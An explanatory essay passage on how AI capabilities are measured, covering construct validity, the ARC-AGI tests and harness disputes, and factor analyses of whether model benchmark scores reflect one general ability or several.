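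Systems can also pass a test without the relevant capacity for more mundane reasons. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) describes several: test questions leak into training data, companies publish their best results selectively, and mislabelled answers distort scores. In some studies, changing only the names in an arithmetic problem changed a model's performance. Mitchell adds that models learn shortcuts, which are statistical patterns in the questions that lead to right answers without the skill being tested.

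The names of tests make these problems harder to notice. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that programmers named a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" and then misled themselves about what it did. He suggested calling it "G0034" and seeing whether anybody still believed that the program understood anything. Mitchell finds the same habit in the names of benchmarks such as the General Language Understanding Evaluation. When models beat human scores on such tests, headlines said that computers were getting better than people at reading. The name of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of academic knowledge published in 2025, suggests even more. A high score on it is good evidence of expert knowledge, but expert knowledge is a form of skill in Chollet's sense.

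Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for how well a test measures what it is said to measure. Kearns explains why it matters with an example from mathematics. People who use AI to file their taxes care about whether it can do the sums, not its score on any particular benchmark. In 2025 Andrew Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity. The rest may still be valid, but their users have to assume so.

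Kearns proposes combining many benchmarks so that their flaws average out. This works for unrelated flaws, such as mislabelled answers, but not for a flaw that affects all the benchmarks at once, such as training for well-known tests.

### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel think the problem starts before anybody writes a test, with what they call the linear model of intelligence, in which every intelligent being has a place on one scale. Narrow AI is below humans, AGI is level with them and superintelligence is above them. The model does not require steady progress. People who predict an "intelligence explosion" also rely on it, since a curve of intelligence against time needs a single quantity on its vertical axis.

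The philosopher Susan Schneider has argued that AI need not become humanlike before it becomes superhuman. She describes "savant systems", including chatbots, which far exceed people in at least one ability and fall well short in others. To match the profile of an ordinary person, such a system would have to get worse at the things it does best. People who expect a humanlike machine to come first may therefore fail to notice that a superhuman one is close.

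Chilson and Schwitzgebel replace the scale with a contrast between familiar and strange intelligence. An intelligence is more familiar the more it resembles ours, either in its results or in how it reaches them. A dog's is more familiar than an octopus's, and AI's is the strangest so far because it shares neither our bodies nor our evolutionary history. They define general intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. By that definition nothing is fully general, including humans, who would fail at most goals in the deep sea or inside a star.

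They conclude that a language model's above-average result on an IQ test is no evidence that it has the other abilities that go with a high IQ in people. They also conclude that an absurd mistake does not prove that a system lacks general intelligence, because a strange intelligence will have blind spots in unfamiliar places. Their example is image classifiers, which can mislabel a picture after changes too small for a person to see. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that the classifiers were responding consistently to features of the pictures that people cannot perceive. Some researchers had concluded from the errors that the classifiers had learned nothing real about the objects. People also make consistent errors when they see optical illusions, and they are not considered unintelligent for it.

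A single wrong answer can't prove that a system lacks general intelligence, but it is some evidence. Suppose general systems get a certain easy question wrong 30% of the time and other systems get it wrong 60% of the time. If a system initially seemed to have a 10% chance of being general, one wrong answer should lower that to about 5%. The pattern of mistakes also matters. A system that fails once on a trick picture has a blind spot, but one that fails on most photographs of kitchens can't be relied on in kitchens, however strange or general its intelligence may be.

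### Is every single scale arbitrary?

The most ambitious claim in their paper is that any single scale of general intelligence must be arbitrary. To build one, somebody would have to list all the types of task, decide how much each counts, and add up the results. Someone else could always build another model that was about equally plausible but gave a very different answer. The technology writer Kevin Kelly makes the same point about animals in an essay that The New Atlantis discusses with approval. He argues that if intelligence had one dimension, we should be able to rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, an octopus and a gorilla.

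When each of two systems is better at a different capacity, their overall ranking depends on how the capacities are weighted. Suppose system A scores 90 in mathematics and 50 in vision, and system B scores 60 and 70. With equal weights, A leads 70 to 65. If vision counts for 70% of the total, B leads 67 to 62. The order changes when the weight on vision passes 60%, and we can't determine the correct weight from the systems themselves.

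How abilities are weighted doesn't change which of two systems ranks higher when one is at least as good as the other at everything. GPT-6.2 Astra came first or tied for first in all four of Kelly and colleagues' categories, so no weighting of those categories could put another model ahead of it.

Most comparisons fall between these extremes, and there the answer depends on how strongly the abilities correlate. Imagine ten tests and two researchers who disagree completely about which matter. One averages the first five and the other averages the last five. If every pair of tests correlates at 0.5, the two averages correlate at

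5 × 0.5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) = 0.83

so the researchers will rank most systems in much the same order even though they haven't a single test in common. If every pair correlates at only 0.1, the figure falls to 0.36 and the rankings have little to do with each other. Chilson and Schwitzgebel half concede this when they say that a single scale loses a great deal of information "to the extent correlations among different dimensions are weak". Whether they are weak is a matter for measurement.

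A purpose can also determine how much weight each capacity gets. A measure of inflation weights the prices of bread, rent and petrol by how much households spend on each, and it is useful even though it isn't a fact about prices in general. Similarly, someone who wants to know how much office work a system can do has a reason to ignore its sense of balance.

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, try to avoid the difficulty by dropping the word "intelligence". They propose measuring generality by a system's average performance over the tasks in its environment, without assuming that any hidden quality produces that performance. This is a sensible simplification, but deciding how often each task occurs in the environment still means choosing weights.

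They also propose to plot a system's success against the difficulty of the tasks. Two systems can have the same average even if one fails only on the hardest tasks and the other fails on trivial ones. They count a system as general if its success drops cleanly at some level of difficulty rather than being scattered across levels. This would distinguish a jagged system from an even one with the same average. But it requires a single order of difficulty, and Kelly and colleagues found that models do worst on the kinds of question people do best on. A model's success could therefore look scattered when tasks are ordered by their difficulty for people, but regular when they are ordered by their difficulty for the model.

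### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet designed a series of tests to measure intelligence as he defines it, and their history shows how quickly a good test can lose its value. In the first two versions, each task consists of a few pairs of coloured grids. The test taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and apply it to a new grid. Every task has its own rule. The tasks need no language or specialist knowledge, only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist and can be inside one another.

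| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 2019 | March 2025 | March 2026 |
| Task | Find the rule behind a few grids | The same, with rules that interact or take several steps | Play an unfamiliar game without instructions |
| Built to resist | Memorised answers and large training sets | Shallow reasoning | Passive problem-solving and practice on lookalike tasks |
| Time people need | About 30 seconds | About 5 minutes | Usually a few minutes, at most about 20 |
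| Early AI score | About 20% (2020) | 3% (May 2025) | 0.5% (March 2026) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% adapted, 70.3% standard |

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the paper that introduced the third version, reports that language models that answered immediately did badly on ARC-AGI-1, regardless of their size. Scores rose only when models began to reason at length before answering, starting with OpenAI's o1 and o3. On ARC-AGI-2, o3 scored only 3% in May 2025. The winner of that year's competition reached 24%, and by November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 95.8%, according to ARC Prize's results table.

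ARC-AGI-3 was the first major change of format since 2019. The system sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, has a handful of possible actions, and receives no explanation of the rules or the goal. It has to explore, work out what counts as winning, and plan. Its score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the system needs a, it gets

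(h / a)²

up to a cap a little above the human level. A system that takes twice as many actions as people gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first, which serves as a tutorial, is worth only 1/15 of the total. A system that finished just the tutorial of every game at human speed would therefore score 6.7%. At the launch in March 2026 no leading model reached even 1%.

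The paper's statement that "humans can solve 100% of the environments" means that each game can be solved at first sight by some people, though a typical person would not solve them all. The foundation tried each game on ten members of the public and considered it for inclusion only if at least two of them completed it. The baseline for speed also comes only from people who completed the level. A score of 100% therefore requires better performance than an average person's.

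The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reported in May that GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 still scored below 1%. ARC Prize's table shows GPT-5.6 at 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 at 30.2% in July. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.95% in September, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in November.

### General ability or practice at the format

On an optimistic reading, models got better at handling unfamiliar problems, which is what the test was meant to detect. The games that count are private, and the foundation deliberately made them unlike the 25 public ones, so a model could not have seen them in training. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model took fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It worked out each game's rules, wrote them down as logical statements, and invented a shorthand for tracking play. That looks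 much more like learning than recall. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, presents the result as effective parity with people and a large leap for leading models.

The sceptical explanation is that developers trained their models for this kind of task, and there is good evidence that this happened with earlier versions of ARC. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning mentioned the colours that the numbers in ARC grids stand for. The prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor the colours, so the training data must have included plenty of ARC material. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could go further by having a model invent millions of similar tasks, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. Keeping the real questions secret doesn't prevent this, because the model can practise on similar ones.

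Simple systems can also solve a surprising share of the grid puzzles. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) describes a program with no neural network that solves 13% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks by searching for short rules that fit the examples. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a neural network with 76 million parameters, tiny by current standards, reached 36% on the competition's public leaderboard. Nobody would call either system general, so the false-pass rate in the earlier calculation is well above zero for partial success on ARC-AGI-2. Neither system came near the competition's 85% target.

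That year four teams passed 85%, and the best scored 91.25%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that reached 87% on ARC-AGI-2 and 76% on ARC-AGI-3 with a freely available language model on modest hardware. In ARC-AGI-3's games, its agents test guesses about the rules and save what they learn in files. Frieder attributes the scores to many complementary engineering choices. Some of the intelligence behind such a result belongs to the engineer who decided that the agents should keep these files.

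In ARC Prize's table, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, have similar scores on ARC-AGI-2 (83.9% and 81.7%) but very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 (72.4% and 2.6%). Even if part of that gap comes from differences in test conditions, anyone who took ARC-AGI-2's grid puzzles as a measure of general problem-solving would have expected the two models to be similarly capable. Dhar and colleagues similarly found in 2025 that scores on the first two versions were a poor guide to which models people preferred in blind comparisons and to performance on practical tasks. Preference is a loose measure of ability, so the comparison between ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 is stronger evidence.

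#### The dispute over the setup

GPT-6.2 Astra scores 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard setup and 100% with an adapter. The model is the same in both cases, but the software around it, usually called a harness, is different. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapter keeps the model's full reasoning from one move to the next and condenses it when it grows too long. Gemini 4 Argon gains even more from an adapter, rising from 49.8% to 97.5%. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) takes a sceptical view of the similar gap between the earlier GPT-6 Astra's two scores.

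That suspicion is justified for some harnesses. Before the launch, researchers built one around a few of the public games. It raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another, so it evidently supplied a strategy that suited particular games. The adapter supplies no strategy. It only keeps the model from losing its train of thought, and it would do the same in any long task. A person who forgot their reasoning after every move would also play badly, and we would blame their memory.

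The results at different levels of effort support this interpretation. On the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at maximum effort. With the adapter, it scored at least 98.4% at every level from medium upwards. Extra effort made up for some of the lost memory, but made little difference once the adapter restored it. The lower score therefore reflects the model's reasoning less than its ability to work from notes. It is also closer to human performance than it looks, because a model that scores 70.3% while completing every level at an even pace takes about 19% more actions than the human baseline.

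Even without the adapter, GPT-6 Astra scored eight times the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 had in July, so the adapter does not explain the whole rise. The model itself improved a great deal within two months, but outsiders cannot tell how much of that came from practice on similar games, because OpenAI has not published its training data. The best evidence would be a test in a format that nobody had prepared for. Kelly and colleagues' elementary questions come fairly close, and GPT-6 Astra scored only 73.9% on their vision questions under the strict scoring rule, despite a nearly perfect score on ARC-AGI-3. This is evidence against treating ARC-AGI-3 as a measure of general ability, although it is compatible with a real improvement in exploring and planning.

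### Moving the goalposts

Each time a model passes one of these tests, somebody says that the test never measured intelligence. People said the same about chess once computers had mastered it. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", reputedly complained that "as soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore". ARC Prize openly accepts that its target moves, because it designs its tests to measure the remaining gap between AI and people. It is working on ARC-AGI-4, which it hopes to launch in early 2027.

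It is reasonable to change tests when developers train for the old one, because its false-pass rate rises and a pass stops being informative. The test can change while the definition of intelligence stays the same. Chollet stated his criterion in 2019, long before any model did well by it, and it has not changed since.

Sceptics still have to revise their views when a model passes a good test that they expected it to fail. In April 2026 *ARC-AGI-3* described machines that adapt efficiently enough to produce major innovations as "still well outside our reach". By September a model was learning new games in fewer moves than most people. Faisal reports that ARC Prize now cites an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a product of the same abilities that its games test. Someone who thought such results were unlikely, and whose view of AI is exactly the same after seeing them, is no longer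 using the tests as evidence.

Enthusiasts can be just as selective about which results they question. OpenAI investigated the test conditions for ARC-AGI-3 because GPT-5.6 Sol's low score was puzzling for a model that had solved open problems in mathematics. It found a real fault, and two changes to the settings tripled the score. A surprisingly high score probably wouldn't have prompted the same search. If companies investigate only disappointing results, published scores will drift upwards even when every correction is justified.

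ARC-AGI-4 is supposed to require coming up with new ideas rather than applying known ones. Before any model attempts it, both sides could write down how many general systems and how many other systems they expect to pass.

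## Do the scores of AI models reflect one ability or several?

A single scale can rank AI models sensibly only if their abilities correlate strongly, and on most published benchmarks they do. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, computed the rank correlation, which compares the order of the models rather than their exact scores, for every pair of its best-covered benchmarks. The median was 0.73 across all pairs, 0.79 for pairs from the same category, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories, such as mathematics and coding. The order of models on a coding test therefore predicts their order on a mathematics test almost as well as another mathematics test does.

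In most studies of AI models, the general factor accounts for well over the 40% to 50% of variance that is usual among people. Researchers disagree about the cause, because models differ in size and age, and either difference could make unrelated abilities rise and fall together.

### The first studies

By 2023 there were enough language models for researchers to analyse their scores as psychologists analyse the test scores of a group of people. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they named comprehension (such as answering questions about a passage), reasoning (including arithmetic and pattern puzzles) and language modelling (predicting the next word of ordinary text). Together the three factors explained 82% of the variance in the scores.

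The researchers' best evidence for separate capacities came from instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to answer questions and follow instructions. Instruction-tuned models tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at predicting ordinary text (−0.50), which could not happen if both depended on one general ability. However, only eight of the 29 models were instruction-tuned. The researchers also compared existing models instead of tuning some and leaving others alone, so the tuned models may have differed in other ways.

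The factor model fit the data poorly, scoring 0.70 on a common index where researchers usually want at least 0.9. Some of the groupings were also odd. Judging whether online comments are toxic loaded strongly on the reasoning factor, but in one of the two analyses, reasoning questions from the American law-school admission test loaded on no factor.

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, studied a much larger sample of 591 models. They found one general factor across 12 tests of reasoning, specialist knowledge, mathematics, and reading and writing. According to Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, this factor explains about 66% of the variance. Models with more parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, scored higher on the factor, though each increase in size brought a smaller gain. Ilić and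 Gignac left open whether the factor reflects intelligence or only achievement, the distinction Gignac also drew with Szodorai.

The two results conflict less than they appear to. Burnell and colleagues' 27 tasks had an average correlation of 0.56. The first eigenvalue of the correlation matrix must therefore be at least 1 + 26 × 0.56 = 15.6, so a single component would explain at least about 58% of the variance in the data that they divided into three factors. Those factors also correlated with one another, at between 0.22 and 0.51. Choosing between one ability and three related ones resembles the old dispute over whether a general factor belongs at the top of the hierarchy of human abilities.

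### Why the number of factors varies

Part of the variation comes from the rule for deciding which factors to keep. Under the Kaiser rule, a researcher keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, meaning that it explains more than one average test does. Because the eigenvalues of a set of tests always add up to the number of tests, a factor must explain more than 1/12 of the variance, or 8.3%, when there are 12 tests, but only 2.3% when there are 44. Aviya Maimon and colleagues used this rule together with another on 44 benchmarks and found eight factors, which is not very surprising given the low threshold.

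Parallel analysis is usually stricter. The researcher fills a table of the same size with random numbers, computes its eigenvalues, and repeats this many times. A factor counts only if its eigenvalue is larger than 95% of those from the random tables. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) applied several rules to one set of scores on twelve benchmarks. Parallel analysis and the Kaiser rule both gave one factor. A third rule, which accepts any factor that improves the fit enough to justify the added complexity, gave four.

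The choice of tests matters as much as the rule. A factor is something that at least two tests share, so a capacity that only one test measures cannot form a factor. Zhu's leaderboard had only one benchmark that used images, and Zhu left it out of the main analysis because too few models had taken it. The one-factor result therefore does not cover vision, where Kelly and colleagues found models weakest.

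In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) also found a single factor, which explained 75% of the variance in the scores of 156 models on ten standard benchmarks. They then gave up to ten models three tests adapted from clinical psychology. The combined score correlated 0.86 with the models' average on standard benchmarks, but one part of it, pattern puzzles presented as pictures, correlated only 0.09. This hints that standard benchmarks miss visual reasoning. But with ten models, a measured correlation of 0.09 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, so more models would have to be tested on pictures to show that visual reasoning is a separate ability.

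### Model size as a hidden cause

The selection of models can also create a general factor. If a sample mixes very small models with very large ones, and the large ones are better at everything, every pair of tests will correlate. Kearns argues that this happened in the early studies.

Kearns analysed the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 kinds of reasoning puzzle. Scores on different kinds correlated 0.64 on average. For each kind, Kearns fitted a curve relating score to model size, then measured how much better or worse each model did than expected for its size. These residuals correlated 0.48 on average. The first eigenvalue, which measures the strength of the general factor, fell from 62% of the variance to 49%. Size therefore explains part of the general factor, but three quarters of the average correlation remains after adjusting for size.

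Kearns goes further and calls the general factor "illusory". In an ordinary factor analysis, the largest factor accounted for 72% of the explained variance. When Kearns added model size to the analysis, three factors replaced it, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14%. But the new analysis also rescaled the scores, stretching the differences near the top and bottom of the range. Kearns also ran a version with the rescaling but without size, and the shares were almost the same, at 41%, 37% and 14%, so the factor split because of the rescaling rather than the addition of size.

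Another of Kearns's results suggests that the models share more than size. Kearns predicted the highest fifth of scores on each kind of puzzle from the models' abilities estimated on the other kinds. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 3.56 for predictions from size alone.

Size and general ability also need not be rival explanations. Size corresponds to the budget in the car example. A buyer who wants to know whether a car with a good engine will also have good brakes can rely on the correlation whatever its cause, but the cause matters to someone who wants to know what would happen if a manufacturer improved only the engine.

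In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analyzed answers to individual questions from six of the same public leaderboard's benchmarks, using more than 4,000 of its models. They compared six possible structures. The structure in which each benchmark measures its own unrelated ability fitted the correlations worst. They preferred a structure in which every question draws on a general factor and on one specific to its benchmark. It predicted models' answers to held-out questions more accurately than a single factor did.

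They then measured how each factor changes with model size, after allowing for who submitted the model and how that person had trained it. A tenfold increase in parameters went with a rise of 1.05 units in the general factor and 0.52 in the factor specific to MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge. The other five factors changed by between −0.08 and 0.13. So larger models improve mainly on what the benchmarks have in common, with some extra gain in knowledge.

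Training models to follow instructions affected their abilities unevenly. Models set up for a chat format scored 1.82 units higher on the factor specific to following instructions, but 1.03 units lower on the factor specific to MuSR, a set of long puzzles in story form. The second difference was less consistent. Burnell and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2023. In both studies, larger models did better in all areas, while the later stages of training raised some abilities and lowered others.

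Hardy and colleagues also found that their more flexible structures fitted the data well even after they randomly shuffled the questions among the benchmarks. Benchmark names are therefore a poor guide to how a model's abilities divide.

The choice of summary score matters most for the best models. When Hardy and colleagues ranked models by the general factor instead of the leaderboard's average, about 90% of the models in the top 10% stayed there, but only one model from the top 1% remained in the top 1%.

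### What release dates do to correlations

Companies no longer publish the size of most leading models, so researchers who study those models worry about the effect of release dates instead. Newer models are better at nearly everything, and that alone can produce a high correlation between scores on different tests.

Suppose developers release the same number of models in each of three years. Average mathematics scores are 20, 50 and 80 in successive years, and average vision scores are 30, 50 and 70. Within any one year, both scores have a standard deviation of 10, and the two are completely unrelated. Over the three years together, the covariance is

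(30 × 20 + 0 × 0 + 30 × 20) / 3 = 400

The variance of the mathematics scores is 600 from the differences between years plus 100 from the differences within them, or 700. For vision it is 267 + 100 = 367. The correlation is then

400 / √(700 × 367) = 0.79

although it is zero among models of the same year. Epoch AI gives a real case of the same problem. One of its benchmarks has results for models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Almost any test would put models so far apart in the same order. Another benchmark covers only models released since December 2024, and there tests have more room to disagree.

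To remove the effect of release date, researchers fit a line through each benchmark's scores against date and correlate the residuals, which measure how far each model is ahead of or behind others of its time. Krakauer did this for 19 models that had scores on five benchmarks. Date explained between 47% and 72% of the variance in each benchmark. Removing it reduced the first principal component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%, while five unrelated benchmarks would give 20%. All ten correlations between benchmarks stayed positive and averaged 0.71. In this small sample, a model that was ahead of its time in one subject was usually ahead in the others.

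The two kinds of correlation are useful for different questions. A company choosing a model this month has only recent ones to choose from, so it needs to know whether the best of them at coding is also likely to be the best at analysing documents. Correlations across many years can make that seem much more likely than it is. For somebody asking whether AI's abilities have improved together since 2019, the shared upward trend is the evidence, and the question couldn't be answered with that trend removed from the data.

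Even among models released at the same time, scores on different tests may correlate because some models were built with more computing power than others. Companies often sell a large model alongside a smaller, cheaper one, and the larger one tends to be better at most things.

### Do benchmarks of paid work measure something separate?

In the most careful study of recent models so far, Zhu tested whether "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid work, measure anything that ordinary tests do not. The data come from the 6 July 2026 version of the public leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a company that runs every model under the same conditions. They cover twelve benchmarks and 421 configurations, each of which is one model at one setting for how long it reasons. Four of the benchmarks are economic, including GDPval, in which judges compare models' work on professional tasks. The main results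 use only the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks.

Zhu wrote down four hypotheses, with numerical thresholds, before looking at the scores. This matters because a researcher who chooses the criteria for a factor analysis after seeing the scores can often choose ones that produce a preferred result.

#### The structure of the scores

Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average rank correlation of 0.79. The first eigenvalue was 9.53 out of 12, so the first principal component accounts for 79.4% of the variance. The second eigenvalue was 0.91, below the 1.57 that parallel analysis required to keep a second factor. Zhu therefore kept one factor, and did so again after adjusting for release date. Under the rule fixed in advance, the economic benchmarks have no factor of their own.

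To test how much of the general factor comes from release date, Zhu measured the first factor's share of the variance that all the factors explain. With only one factor, that share is always 100%, so Zhu extracted three, more than the rule supports. The first factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6% when Zhu adjusted for release date, a drop of 14.9 percentage points. Zhu had set a threshold of 15 points in advance, based on a misreading of Kearns, and reports the hypothesis as failed.

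The margin of error, which runs from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7, matters much more than the result missing the threshold by a tenth of a point. The data are compatible with release date having no effect on the general factor's dominance and with an effect twice as large as the estimate. Keeping only one configuration of each model left 89 models and gave a fall of 24.1 points. Release date probably contributes to the general factor, since it also explains about half of the variation in models' scores on that factor, but we cannot tell from these data how much.

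With three factors, all four economic benchmarks loaded mainly on the same one. A set of hard coding tasks that Zhu had classed as scientific and a knowledge test that penalises wrong answers also loaded on it, so it is not clearly a separate capacity for paid work. The three factors were also closely related, with two of the correlations at 0.67 and 0.72. If there is a separate capacity, it may have more to do with carrying out long tasks on a computer than with work as such.

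#### The prediction test

For the other test, Zhu hid one economic benchmark and predicted each model's score on it from the remaining eleven. The simplest prediction used a single index, the model's average on those eleven. The alternative used its scores on three factors. To test the predictions on models that hadn't been used to fit them, Zhu divided the models into five groups, estimated the factors and the prediction formula on four, and predicted the scores of the fifth, repeating this until every group had been left out once.

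The single index explained 77% of the variance in the hidden economic scores, and the three factors explained 81%, removing about a sixth of the error the index left. Squared error fell by 0.037 on average, with a margin of error from 0.019 to 0.055, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. The improvement was clear for three of the four benchmarks individually and uncertain for the fourth.

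These figures come from ridge regression, which predicts with a weighted sum and keeps the weights small. Zhu also tried two learners based on decision trees, which sort models into groups by a series of cut-offs. With those, three factors did worse than one index on all four benchmarks, and the losses, 0.18 and 0.23, were several times larger than the gain under ridge regression. Zhu points out that the tree-based learners were less accurate even with the single index, and that 96 configurations are few for such methods. This defence is reasonable, because a learner that gets much worse when given more information is probably fitting noise. Still, the plan did not specify a learner, and the conclusion depends on which learner one trusts.

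#### How both results can be true

The structural analysis produced one factor, while the prediction test supported several. Both results can be right because a second dimension can exist but be too small for parallel analysis to detect.

The twelve eigenvalues must add up to 12. The first is 9.53, which leaves 2.47 for the other eleven, and the second would have to be 64% of that remainder to exceed the threshold of 1.57. Random tables have no dominant factor, so their second eigenvalue comes out of a much larger remainder. Parallel analysis is therefore a good check for a general factor, but it can easily miss a modest second factor when the general one is very strong. The observed second eigenvalue of 0.91 is four times what an even split of the remainder would give, although chance would also produce some unevenness.

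In the prediction test, by contrast, a second dimension can pass by reducing the error slightly but consistently. Under ridge regression, the three factors also predicted seven of the eight non-economic benchmarks better than the index did. So the index leaves out something about models in general, not just about their performance on the economic benchmarks.

Some of the improvement may have come from the factors reflecting similarities between closely related benchmarks. When Zhu hid one test of command-line work, another remained among the eleven, and the same was true of two tests in which a model serves a simulated customer. Zhu did not try the stricter test of hiding all four economic benchmarks at once.

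A buyer can learn a lot about a model from its average score and a little more from its profile of scores. A gap of four percentage points in explained variance would rarely change a choice between a strong model and a weak one, but it might change a choice between two models with nearly the same average.

### Did reasoning models weaken the general factor?

All these analyses treat the strength of the general factor as fixed, but Krakauer proposes that it rose and then fell. Krakauer argues that all abilities improved together in 2023 because every laboratory was training larger versions of the same kind of model, and that from late 2024, models that reason at length before answering outperformed other models in some subjects but not others. Krakauer divided 22 models into four periods and analysed their scores on four benchmarks covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition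 mathematics and programming.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The last row is the most striking, but it rests on only four models. In Krakauer's simulations of seven models and four unrelated benchmarks, the first component explained 64% or more of the variance by chance one time in twenty. With four models, this would happen more often. A first component of 64% is therefore compatible with no general factor, and also with one as strong as before. Krakauer accepts that the evidence for a second factor in this period is only descriptive.

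The fall from 92% to 80% is based on slightly more data. Krakauer notes that each of these periods is short, so release dates cannot explain the difference. But a correlation of 0.73 measured on seven models has a margin of error from about zero to 0.96. The benchmarks were also getting too easy. On a slightly larger set of five benchmarks, average scores rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods. When models score close to the maximum, the differences between them are small and depend more on chance, which lowers correlations even if the underlying abilities are as closely linked as before.

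The general factor stays strong in the pooled data. As Krakauer added the 22 models one by one in order of release, the first component always explained at least 90% of the variance, and it ended at 93%. Newer data are also evidence against a collapse of the general factor. At least half of the configurations on Zhu's leaderboard date from September 2025 or later, well into the era of reasoning models, and the average correlation across the 96 with complete scores was 0.79.

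Krakauer also argues that the general factor hides trade-offs, so that models gain in one skill at the expense of another. The evidence is that after Krakauer subtracted the first component from the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks, seven of the ten correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. Arithmetic alone would produce this. Because the five benchmarks had almost equal weights in the component, subtracting it leaves each model with five residuals that add up to roughly zero, and a model that is above zero on some must be below zero on others. If five quantities with equal variances always add up to zero, their correlations average

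−1 / (5 − 1) = −0.25

whether or not there is any trade-off.

The residual scores, which remain after removing the general factor, correlated at 0.59 between competition mathematics and graduate-level science, and at 0.53 between school arithmetic and short programming tasks. Between science and school arithmetic, they correlated at −0.80. This suggests that difficult reasoning and routine execution form two groups beneath the general factor, but nineteen models are too few to establish this division.

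### Epoch AI's index and "Claudiness"

If benchmarks correlate so strongly, a single number should be a good summary of a model, and Epoch AI publishes one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it, the Epoch Capabilities Index. They wanted to compare models that had never taken the same tests. Their data held 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They assumed that a score depends on the gap between a model's capability C and a benchmark's difficulty D:

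score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here α measures how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If α is 2, a model half a unit above the difficulty scores 73%, and one a unit above scores 88%. A computer then searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known scores at once. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared through a chain of other models and benchmarks.

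The index works well for something so simple. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, it explains an average of 81% of the variance in scores, although those same scores were used to fit it. A fairer test used the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by the time people need to do them, which played no part in the fit. The index's capability estimates explained 85% of the variance in the logarithm of task length, while individual benchmarks explained a median of 62%.

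Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number cannot capture a model's capabilities and that they chose it for simplicity. Some of its prediction errors are systematic. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines what the single number leaves out. Its author, Burnham, ran a principal component analysis on the data behind the index. The first component weighted every benchmark positively and explained about half of the variance. The second, which was borderline significant in parallel analysis, gave positive weights to benchmarks in which a model operates a computer or works through a long job, and negative weights to vision and very advanced mathematics. Burnham could not name this combination until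 a colleague said, "it's Claude". The five highest-scoring models on this component were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

"Claudiness" is weak evidence for a second capacity. Burnham had to fill many gaps in the table with scores from the five most similar models, which may have distorted the smaller components. Models from one company also share training data and methods, so five Claude models are closer to one observation than to five. Hardy and colleagues analysed open models and found that less than 4% of the variation in scores came from particular contributors' models doing relatively well on particular benchmarks, which suggests that such specialities exist elsewhere but are small.

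The component is more interesting as evidence about how models acquire their abilities. Anthropic had concentrated on coding and on tasks that a model carries out by itself, and its models improved at those without excelling at advanced mathematics. Burnham takes this as a small sign that the general factor is "contingent", meaning that developers must work on each ability separately, rather than "deep", meaning that one underlying ability improves them all. If a company worked on every ability at once, the same high correlations would appear in either case.

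## Does improving one capacity improve the others?

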